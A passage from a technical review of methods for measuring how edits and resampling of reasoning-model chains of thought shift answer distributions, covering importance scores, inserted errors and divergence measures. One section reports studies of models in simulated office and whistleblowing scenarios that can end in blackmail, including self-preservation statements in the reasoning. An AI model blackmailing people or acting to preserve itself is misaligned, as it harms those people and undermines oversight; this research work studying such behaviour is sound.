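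$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\bigr]$$

Bogdan and colleagues compare the meanings of two sentences by using a small model to turn each into a vector. They count the sentences as different if the cosine similarity of the vectors is below 0.8, the median for the pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data.

The filter can make a large difference. Suppose that 80% of the continuations after the original sentence end in answer A. Of the 100 replacements, 90 restate the sentence and also lead to A 80% of the time, while the other ten lead to A only 20% of the time. Without the filter, A's share after replacement is 74%, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. With the filter, only the ten count, so the share is 20% and the divergence is 0.83. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered measure may overestimate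 the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat, but the example shows that it should underestimate their importance. The filter's drawback is that the larger divergence rests on only ten continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

They tested the measure on DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They started with 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, for 20 responses averaging 144 sentences. They left out the rest of a response once more than 98% of the continuations gave the same answer.

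GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Calculations were the most common type, at 33%, followed by recalled facts at 20%, plans at 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, at 14%. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, and the same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This may be because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. For example, once the model has stated a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will probably do so whichever sentence comes next.

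Part of the pattern may come from position, since an early sentence has more of the response left to influence. Sentences that set up the problem, near the start, had fairly high importance, and statements of the final answer had the lowest. Small samples are a less likely explanation, because they tend to inflate KL divergence, and this should affect calculations more than plans, since replacements for calculations differ in meaning less often. A larger concern is that the results come from ten problems, all chosen because the model was unsure of the answer.

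Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the model calculated a difference of 89. The sentence stating this result made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark that the difference seemed large, and that remark made it 32 points more likely to recheck its steps. Comparing only final answers would miss both effects if the answer stayed the same.

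As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measured how the probabilities of those tokens changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results in 19 of 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods should disagree somewhat, because blocking attention is meant to capture only direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences. But the correlations are too low to use one method as a substitute for the other.

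*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises the resampling method for needing too much computation and for not being local enough, since it changes all the text after the chosen sentence. With 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences and an average of about 2,100 tokens left to write, one response does require about 30 million tokens, compared with about a million for the token-level method of Bigelow and colleagues. The lack of locality matters less for estimating uncertainty, where one usually wants to know the total effect on the answer. The paper also overlooks the measure used in the page-number example when it claims that resampling gives no attributions from one sentence to another.

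### Ideas that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object that counterfactual importance removes an idea from only one place, so the measured effect is too small if the model restates the idea later. In the example above, A's share fell from 80% to 20% when the sentence had a different meaning. If the idea came back in a quarter of those continuations, and they again ended in A 80% of the time, they would account for the whole 20%, and the continuations without the idea would never have ended in A.

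Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a resilience score:

1. Resample the response from the position of the chosen sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

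A score of 3 means that the idea came back three times before it disappeared. Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the idea has disappeared completely:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\bigr]$$

They applied both measures to four open reasoning models in a simulated office scenario that could end in several kinds of action, including blackmail. For each model, they took 20 responses and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. All types of sentence looked about equally important when measured by ordinary counterfactual importance, but plans stood out when measured by counterfactual++ importance. Statements about the model's own survival had resilience scores of about 1 to 4, the lowest of any type, and a counterfactual++ importance of only about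 0.001 to 0.003.

A KL divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change from a 50/50 split to about 54/46. Two samples of 100 continuations from the same 50/50 distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average, so values this small are effectively zero. This is good evidence that removing those statements hardly changed the outcome, although it doesn't show what the model was computing internally.

The high importance of plans is harder to interpret. The original filter depends only on the replacement sentence. All the continuations have the same prefix up to that sentence, so choosing among them is equivalent to choosing the intervention. The counterfactual++ filter also depends on everything the model writes afterwards, so it may select for other properties of the continuation. In the binary-digit problem, keeping only the continuations that never mention converting to decimal might leave many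 short responses in which the model quickly settled on 20. The remaining continuations would then contain more wrong answers partly because many ended before the model could reconsider.

Resampling every restated sentence until the idea is gone reduces this bias because it doesn't discard the longer continuations, but it doesn't help when the sentence nearly describes the outcome. A model that never writes down a plan to do something is unlikely to end up doing it, so removing every version of the plan almost guarantees a different result. Some of the measured importance of plans therefore comes from how the measure is defined.

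### Sentences the model wouldn't have written

Lanham and colleagues inserted text that the model hadn't produced. Macar and colleagues call such an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text after the existing prefix, and off-policy if not. To make an on-policy insertion that expresses doubt, for example, they sample many of the model's continuations from the chosen point and pick one that does.

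They compared the two approaches in the office scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised a question, suggested an alternative, or otherwise gave the model a reason to reconsider. Off-policy sentences had near-zero effects on the final decision. Sentences resampled in place had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

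Macar and colleagues also checked whether the text right after the insertion responded to it. They classed each case as no effect, an acknowledgement without a change of direction, or a change of plan. The share with no effect depended on the type of problem:

| Where the inserted sentence came from | Office scenario | Whistleblowing scenario | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
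| Another model's reasoning | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| The same model, in another response | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The advantage of sentences resampled in place doesn't seem to be universal. The model was least likely to ignore them in the two decision scenarios, but in maths it ignored them more often than any other kind of sentence. Handwritten sentences changed the plan in 65% of maths cases, compared with 55% for resampled ones. Resampled sentences still scored highest in maths on a separate 0–5 rating of the size of the effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

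It's also unclear why these edits have more effect in some cases than in others. The model may notice foreign text and disregard it. But when Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested recent reasoning models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, the models detected such edits with only very modest accuracy. They were about as good at detecting changes to their own reasoning as to another model's. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model might react to inserted text without being able to identify it.

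Another possibility is that resampled sentences are more specific to their context. One of Macar and colleagues' handwritten insertions was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go almost anywhere. In another example, the model had just suggested that someone might have a colleague's passcode, and the resampled insertion was "However, that's speculative", which responds directly to that suggestion. Using token probabilities to help choose sentences didn't close the gap, so a sentence that looks likely isn't enough to do so.

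When the goal is to measure uncertainty, there is a more basic reason to prefer replacements that the model would produce. Inserting a sentence that the model would almost never write, as with "coconut" in the head-of-state example, shows little about how likely the model was to change course on its own. It can still show how the model handles unexpected text, which matters when a tool or another person adds text to the prefix.

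### Flipping earlier answers to right or wrong

A sentence such as "let me try a different approach" is neither right nor wrong, so replacing it can't show whether correcting a mistake helps. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses tasks in which every item of a long answer has exactly one correct value. In ordinary responses, when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the model got only about half of the later ones right. The earlier mistakes may have caused the later ones, or some problems may just be harder than others.

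To separate the two explanations, they edited the models' answers in a task that requires swapping A with T and C with G in a DNA sequence. Each output letter depends on a single input letter, so an earlier mistake doesn't change which later letters are correct. The models in the benchmark averaged only 37.8% correct. Scoring is by position, so one dropped letter can make everything after it count as wrong.

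Amit and colleagues took a model's answer up to a chosen letter and changed some of the earlier letters, either correcting wrong ones or replacing right ones with random wrong ones. The model then wrote the chosen letter again, and they compared it with what the same model wrote at that position after its unedited answer. The experiment had 51,260 trials, including 4,910 with unedited answers.

Earlier mistakes caused later ones, and introducing mistakes had a larger effect than removing them. After adjustment for the correctness of the last ten letters, corrupting the answer so far lowered the probability that the next letter was correct by an average of 21 percentage points over the range of edits tested. Correcting it raised the probability by 8 points.

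They also conclude that the correctness of the whole answer so far matters about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. When they adjust each effect for the other, going from entirely wrong to entirely right raises the probability by 0.37 for the whole answer and 0.19 for the last ten letters. But changing the whole answer takes many more edits. If the model has written 50 letters, corrupting ten early ones lowers the overall share of correct letters by 0.2, which lowers the probability by about 7 percentage points. Corrupting the last ten lowers it by the same 7 points plus another 19. This calculation treats the fitted curves as straight lines, but it suggests that one recent mistake lowers the probability more than three times as much as one early mistake.

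The result may not apply directly to other mistakes. Amit and colleagues spread their edits evenly over the answer, while a model's own mistakes vary in kind and often cluster. A model may also use the letters it has already written to keep its place in the input, in which case random letters would do harm by making it lose its place. Each item in this task is independent of the others, whereas a step of reasoning may reveal an error in an earlier step.

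### When the model recovers

How often a model recovers from an inserted mistake depends heavily on how hard the task is for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct responses, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU (general-knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

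The inserted mistakes were numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two sets, so the kind of mistake might have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tried verbal mistakes on GSM8K and numerical mistakes on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems. The first led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases and the second in 64.5%, so difficulty mattered more than the kind of mistake. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be somewhat too high, because human annotators checked one sample of cases that a simple rule had classed as following the mistake and found that the model had ignored it in 40% of them.

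When the answer stays correct, the model may have noticed and fixed the mistake, or continued as if it weren't there. Jia and Mu had another language model separate the two cases, but the share of correct-answer continuations judged to have silently ignored the mistake ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the judge's prompt. A divergence near zero is therefore ambiguous, even when a judge model has read the continuations.

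Models trained to reason at length recover more reliably. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers made seven kinds of change, such as inserting a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points in each model's own reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, a majority of the continuations reached the correct answer for nearly every problem. Larger models usually did better, so Jia and Mu's error rates for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are probably a poor guide to the strongest current models. However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved without intervention, so there was little uncertainty to reveal.

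The final answers also don't show how much the reasoning changed. A paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote 390% more after a wrong step, but it also wrote 404% more after a *correct* step from another model, so recovering from a mistake can't explain most of the increase.

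Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its meaning but reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8% in the text that models wrote after a paraphrase. This complicates measures that treat sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable, since a change of tone can also affect the answer.

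The choice of comparison point can also hide an effect. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four models, which reason in a separate section before giving the final answer. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning section but then gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Comparing only the final answers would suggest that the mistake usually made no difference, even though it changed the conclusion of the reasoning.

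Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the mistake internally without mentioning it. The recoveries continued when the researchers hid the original question and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", which counts against the simpler explanation that the models solve the problem again when writing the final answer.

Recovery was much rarer when the mistake was the model's own. Of R1-8B's ordinary GSM8K responses, 17.5% reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning section, and only about a ninth of those gave the correct final answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model makes its own mistakes mostly on problems it finds hard, whereas Phan and colleagues inserted mistakes into easy problems too. Even so, a model that recovers from most inserted mistakes may be much worse at recovering from its own.

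Prompting the model to doubt itself helps in some cases. Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after an intervention early in the reasoning. The share of logic problems that most continuations solved rose by 20.5 percentage points when the intervention was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar limit in four open models, based on 27,568 continuations. Inserting a statement of uncertainty, expressed as a percentage, steered the models away from wrong paths, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known.

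## Turning two sets of continuations into a number

Suppose that 70% of a model's continuations end in King Charles, 20% in Queen Elizabeth and 10% in people who were never monarchs. An intervention changes these shares to 40%, 50% and 10%. The measured size of the change depends on the formula that compares the two sets of shares, but can depend even more on which answers the researcher counts as different.

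### What counts as a different answer

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is the share of the probability that moved. Here it is 0.30, because 30% of the probability moved from Charles to Elizabeth. The result depends on which continuations count as the same answer. A researcher who recorded only whether the answer was a British monarch would get 0, because 90% of the continuations name one both before and after the intervention. A researcher who compared exact strings could get 0.70 if the intervention also made the model write "Charles III" instead of "King Charles".

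Merging categories can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to parliamentary debates. The distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49 with detailed labels and 0.32 with broad ones. GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B were tied at 0.57 on the detailed labels, but GPT-5 was closer to the annotators on the broad ones, at 0.33 compared with 0.40.

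Even when the answer is a single label, the result can depend on which part of the reply is scored. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classify a borrower 100 times at each of three temperatures. One prompt asked for the classification first and an explanation after it. In some replies, the model began with "High risk", worked through the rules, and corrected itself to "Medium risk", which was right. Scoring only the first label would count these replies as wrong, although the model was right every time if one reads the whole reply. An intervention that only moved the explanation in front of the label could therefore seem to change the model's judgement.

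Some continuations never reach a readable answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) puts these in a separate category. Leaving them out could make an intervention look harmless even if it stopped half the continuations from finishing.

When answers are longer, researchers can group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but they should group both sets together. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for methods that models propose under different amounts of information. If researchers grouped each set separately, they wouldn't know whether the first group in one set meant the same as the first group in the other.

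### Stories, next tokens and hidden states

Researchers can score a story on its features, since it has no final answer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short love story about a nurse and made the story begin with "At the altar, the nurse and". In some conditions the opening continued with "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Three other models judged about 200 stories per condition on four features, and Rios-Sialer averaged their verdicts.

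| Feature | "At the altar, the nurse and" | The same, plus "his partner" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is male | 0.023 | 0.867 |
| Nurse is female | 0.917 | 0.116 |
| Different-sex couple | 0.949 | 0.683 |
| Same-sex couple | 0.033 | 0.199 |

Rios-Sialer measures distance as the square root of the average squared difference between feature scores. For these averages, the distance is 0.60 across all four features, 0.82 across the two about the nurse's sex, and 0.22 across the two about the couple. The 0.82 is the least informative because the word "his" already states the nurse's sex. The change in the couple is more interesting because the added words don't require it.

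Scores also depend on the judge. For stories written from the prompt alone, Claude Opus gave an average female-nurse score of 0.602 and GPT-5 gave 0.856. This 0.25 gap is larger than the effect of adding "At the altar, the nurse and", which raised the three judges' average by 0.19. A comparison is therefore meaningful only if the same judges score both sets of continuations. Averages can also hide a change in the distribution. If half the texts are fully toxic and half are harmless, the average toxicity is the same as if every text were moderately toxic.

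Another option is to compare the model's probabilities for the next token, which avoids sampling noise and the need to generate whole responses. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to find where in a model information about the user's identity affects the output, because generating full responses for every layer would take too much computation. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the divergence, and they were mostly the beginnings of words associated with the user's identity, so the next token was evidently a reasonable substitute for the full response. This method would work poorly where the effect appears only later, as with the year in the head-of-state question.

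One can also compare hidden states, which may reveal a change before it appears in the text. But the distance between two activation vectors has no obvious unit, and two distant states may lead to the same answers. One still has to generate continuations from both states to find out whether the difference affects the outcome.

### One change, five numbers

Once the outcomes are fixed, each set of continuations gives a probability for each outcome. Let $p=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ be the distribution before the intervention and $q=(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ the one after it. Jensen–Shannon divergence, the last measure in the table, also uses their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2=(0.55, 0.35, 0.1)$.

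| Measure | Formula | Value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$ | 0.30 | 1 |
| L2 distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2}$ | 0.42 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |
| KL from $p$ to $q$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$ | 0.21 nats | none |
| KL from $q$ to $p$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$ | 0.23 nats | none |
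| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel m)$ | 0.054 nats | $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the share of probability that moved, and it limits how well anyone could tell the two conditions apart. If total variation is 0.30 and a coin toss decides which prefix the model continues, someone who sees only the final answer can guess the prefix correctly at most $(1+0.30)/2=65\%$ of the time.

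L2 distance squares the differences, so it gives more weight to one large change than to many small ones. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $p_i/q_i$ over answers drawn from $p$, so it grows quickly when answers that are fairly common under $p$ are very rare under $q$. Its value usually changes if one swaps the distributions. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite. Base-2 logarithms give both divergences in bits, with values 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms.

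Different measures can rank the effects of two interventions differently. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also asked Gemini for the best music album ever, 50 times per condition. At a temperature of 1.3, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 88% of the time and *Abbey Road* 12% of the time. When the prompt mentioned that the user was American, the split was 52% to 46%, with 2% for *Pet Sounds*. For a Nigerian user, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 76% of the time, and the reported distances imply that it never chose *Abbey Road* and that the other 24% went to albums absent from the baseline.

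The American prompt had the larger effect by total variation (0.36 to 0.24), but the Nigerian prompt had the larger effect by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.18 to 0.12 bits). Total variation treats all shifts in probability alike, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence gives extra weight to answers that appear in only one of the two sets. The order was also reversed at a temperature of 2.0. Neither ranking is wrong, because moving the most probability and introducing the most new answers are different effects.

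### Answers that were never sampled

Suppose that five of 100 continuations after a replacement sentence end in answer B, and none of the 100 after the original sentence do. The KL divergence from the replacement distribution to the original contains the term $0.05\ln(0.05/0)$, so it is infinite. In the other direction it is 0.05, because an answer that never appears after the original sentence contributes nothing. Bogdan and colleagues put the replacement first in their formula for counterfactual importance, so the raw value is infinite whenever replacing a sentence produces an answer that never appeared with the original. This is a problem because new answers are among the effects one most wants to measure.

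A count of zero also seldom means that an answer is impossible. *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026), a study of piano music, describes the same problem with notes of the scale, where a count of zero doesn't show whether an event never happens or is just rare. The usual remedy is to smooth the distributions before comparing them, which gives every outcome a little probability.

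The result depends heavily on the amount added. Adding 1 to every count, known as Laplace smoothing, brings the infinite divergence down to 0.06 nats. Adding 0.5, as the piano study does, gives 0.08. Adding $10^{-8}$ to each probability, as in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), gives 0.72, twelve times the first result from the same data. Adding a very small constant is less cautious than it may look, because it means assuming that the missing answer had a probability of about one in a hundred million, which 100 continuations can't establish.

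Adding whole counts has the opposite problem when there are many possible answers. With 16 continuations and 20 answers, Laplace smoothing adds 20 invented counts to 16 real ones and pulls both distributions towards an even spread. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that when the second distribution is estimated from $N$ samples with $K$ possible outcomes, smoothing it raises the average KL divergence from a known first distribution by at most $\ln\frac{N+K}{N+1}$. This limit is 0.01 nats for 100 samples and two answers, but 0.75 nats for 16 samples and 20 answers.

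Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is positive wherever either distribution is. In the example with five continuations against none, it is 0.018 nats without smoothing. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) uses it to compare successive next-token distributions when only the most likely tokens' probabilities are available, and reports that adding $10^{-12}$ inside the logarithms did not change the results. Missing tokens still cause some error, because a token that falls just below the cut-off is treated as having zero probability.

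### Why thresholds don't carry over

A threshold chosen for one measure has no fixed equivalent in another. If an answer falls from 50% to 40% and the only other answer gains the difference, the total variation is 0.10 and the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.02 nats. If the answer falls from 11% to 1% instead, the total variation is still 0.10, but the KL divergence is 0.17 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation, so a very small KL divergence rules out a large movement of probability. KL divergence can still be large when the total variation is small.

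With two possible answers, L2 distance is always $\sqrt2$ times the total variation. With more, the relationship depends on how widely the probability is spread. If a model first chooses evenly among ten answers and then evenly among ten completely different ones, the total variation is 1, the maximum, but the L2 distance is only 0.45. Bigelow and colleagues required an L2 distance above 0.6 in their survival analysis, so that change wouldn't count as a fork. The same is true of any complete change between even spreads over six or more answers each. The survival test could therefore miss some real forks in their open-ended tasks, where there can be many different wrong answers.

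Unlike the other measures in the table, L2 distance can also increase when answers are merged. If two answers each gain 0.1 and two others each lose 0.1, the distance is 0.20. Merging the two that gained and the two that lost raises it to 0.28.

It also matters which distributions the threshold applies to. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues look for a total variation above 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 between neighbouring positions on the base path. Their earlier threshold of 0.6 applied to two alternative tokens at the same position. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and answers A and B then have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after the first token, and 0.1 and 0.9 after the second. The total variation between the two branches is 0.80. Before the choice, answer A has a probability of $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, so writing the likelier token raises it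 by only 0.24, which is the total variation between the neighbouring positions.

### A distance for embedded text

When there are no natural categories, researchers can turn each continuation into an embedding, a vector that is meant to be close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a way to compare two sets of embedded replies:

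1. Sample the same number of replies from the original and the changed prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair made up of one original and one changed reply.
4. Take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of similarities.

If the intervention has no effect, a reply from the changed prompt should be about as similar to an original reply as two original replies are to each other. Rauba and colleagues compare similarities instead of embeddings because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to estimate a full distribution from a modest sample. The similarities also need to be sorted into bins, because two collections of precise decimal numbers would rarely share a value. Without bins, the divergence would be near its maximum even if nothing had changed.

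The method can miss a change in uncertainty. Suppose the original replies are split evenly between two unrelated answers, and the intervention makes the model give the first answer every time. About half of the pairs of original replies match. About half of the pairs that combine an original reply with a changed one also match, because half of the original replies are the first answer. The two sets of similarities are therefore nearly identical and the divergence is close to zero, even though the model's uncertainty has disappeared. Rauba and colleagues warn that their test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores.

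Including the similarities *within* the changed set solves this case. If every embedding has length 1, adding the average similarity within each set and subtracting twice the average similarity across them gives the squared L2 distance between the sets' average embeddings, which is $0.5+1-2\times0.5=0.5$ in the example. This fits the framework of Bigelow and colleagues, which allows the outcome to be an embedding instead of a final answer. Different sets can still have the same average embedding, for example when one is split evenly between two opposite extremes and the other lies halfway between them.

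### How much uncertainty a token resolves

KL divergence is harder to interpret than total variation, but it has a direct connection to uncertainty. As before, $o_w$ is the outcome distribution after token $w$, and $o=\sum_w p(w)\,o_w$ is the mixture of these branches, weighted by the token probabilities $p(w)$. Take the KL divergence of each branch from this mixture, and average it using the token probabilities:

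$$\sum_w p(w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(o_w\parallel o)=\sum_{w,a}p(w)\,o_w(a)\ln\frac{p(w)\,o_w(a)}{p(w)\,o(a)}=I(W;A)$$

The product $p(w)\,o_w(a)$ is the probability of getting both the token and the answer. The right-hand side therefore matches the definition of mutual information, $I(W;A)$, which measures how much knowing the token $W$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $A$. Splitting the logarithm gives the same quantity as a difference in entropy:

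$$I(W;A)=H(o)-\sum_w p(w)\,H(o_w)$$

In the example with token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the outcome distribution before the choice is 0.66/0.34, with an entropy of 0.64 nats. Each branch has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so choosing the token resolves 0.32 nats, about half of the uncertainty. The KL divergence from the mixture is 0.16 nats for the more likely branch and 0.69 for the other, and their weighted average gives the same result, $0.7\times0.16+0.3\times0.69\approx0.32$.

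Jensen–Shannon divergence is the special case of two branches with equal weights. If a fair coin decides which of two prefixes the model continues, the divergence is the information that the answer gives, on average, about which prefix was chosen. Its maximum is therefore $\ln2$, the entropy of the coin flip.

*IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason with fewer tokens, scores tokens by the same kind of mutual information. It relies on the chain rule, by which the information each token provides about the answer, given the text before it, adds up to the information the whole response provides. The paper also states that keeping the highest-scoring tokens best preserves this total, but this doesn't follow. If the answer depends on whether two coins match, the first coin provides no information by itself and the second provides all of it given the first, so keeping only the second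 would preserve none.

Mutual information also explains why next-token entropy limits how important a fork can be on average. A token can't provide more information about the answer than the token's own entropy, which is 0.61 nats for a 0.7/0.3 choice. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves a related limit for whole reasoning steps, conditional on all the other steps, and uses it to justify removing low-entropy steps.

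Studies of hidden states sometimes use the same term for a different quantity. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) relates a model's hidden states to the *correct* answer, whether or not the model gives it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends that analysis and estimates the relationship with a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence. A token where that measure peaks may not have resolved much uncertainty about the model's own answer.

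### Sampled and greedy paths

Because $o$ is defined as the mixture $\sum_w p(w)\,o_w$, the outcome distribution stays the same on average when the model samples its next token. In the example, the probability of answer A rises from 0.66 to 0.90 in 70% of cases and falls to 0.10 in the other 30%, so its average stays at 0.66. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the current holdings.

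Greedy decoding breaks this balance, because A then always rises to 0.90. Bigelow and colleagues use greedy base paths, so some of the movement they observe may come from always choosing the most likely token. The drift doesn't have to favour the answer that led at the start, as the move from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara showed.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sample their paths and use the same settings for the continuations, so the average distribution shouldn't drift. If answer A becomes steadily more common when averaged over many sampled paths, by more than sampling noise can explain, the temperature or another setting probably differs between the paths and the continuations. Leaving out unlikely tokens, as Bigelow and colleagues do with those below 5% probability, can also shift the average distribution slightly. The mutual-information identity then applies only to the remaining tokens,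 with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

The identity and the absence of drift both follow from the definitions, so they hold whether or not the model's answers are any good. In the example, entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.33 nats whichever token the model writes, but the average probability of the correct answer doesn't change. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that falling entropy doesn't by itself imply progress towards a correct answer.

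### Choosing a measure

Total variation over answers grouped by meaning is usually the best choice for finding forks and reporting the effect of a single intervention. It is measured as a share of continuations, needs no smoothing, and doesn't shrink when the answers are widely spread.

Total variation can also be used to study a whole path. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues add up the total variation between successive checkpoints, usually 16 tokens apart, and divide the distance from start to end by this sum. The result is 1 for a path that never doubles back and lower for one that does. If a model starts evenly split among three answers, settles on the first and then switches to the second, the steps are 0.67 and 1, the distance from start to end is 0.67, and the ratio is 0.40. Sampling noise adds a little to every step, which makes the path look longer.

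KL divergence from the mixture is the right measure for dividing uncertainty among tokens, because the contributions add up on average. It is less suitable for comparing two arbitrary prefixes, because rare answers and the choice of smoothing can dominate the result. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives new answers more weight without becoming infinite, so it is useful when they are the main concern, as they might be with the Nigerian album recommendations. L2 distance makes most sense for averages of feature scores or embeddings, which are not probability distributions.

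## Telling a real difference from sampling noise

Two sets of continuations will usually differ even when they come from the same prefix. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a researcher samples 30 continuations, then another 30 with nothing changed. The first set might split 17 to 13 and the second 14 to 16. That is a total variation distance of 0.10, which is about the average for two sets of this size. With 200 continuations in each set, the average is still 0.04.

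In general, if answer $k$ has probability $p_k$ and each set contains $n$ continuations, the average distance between two sets from the same prefix is roughly

$$\sum_k \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi n}}$$

The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many continuations. It is also larger when the model is more uncertain. With 30 continuations in each set, the average distance from noise alone is zero if the model always gives the same answer, 0.06 if it splits 90/10 between two answers, 0.10 if two answers are equally likely, and 0.18 if four are. Places where the model is uncertain will therefore seem more sensitive to interventions, even if the interventions do nothing.

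Searching a whole response for sudden changes makes false positives more likely. With two equally likely answers and 30 continuations in each set, the distance exceeds 0.20 about 9% of the time by chance. A 100-token response in which the model stayed evenly split throughout would show about nine such jumps between neighbouring tokens.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Every intervention study needs a null comparison. The researcher samples two sets of continuations from the unchanged prefix and measures the divergence between them in the same way as the divergence between continuations with and without the intervention.

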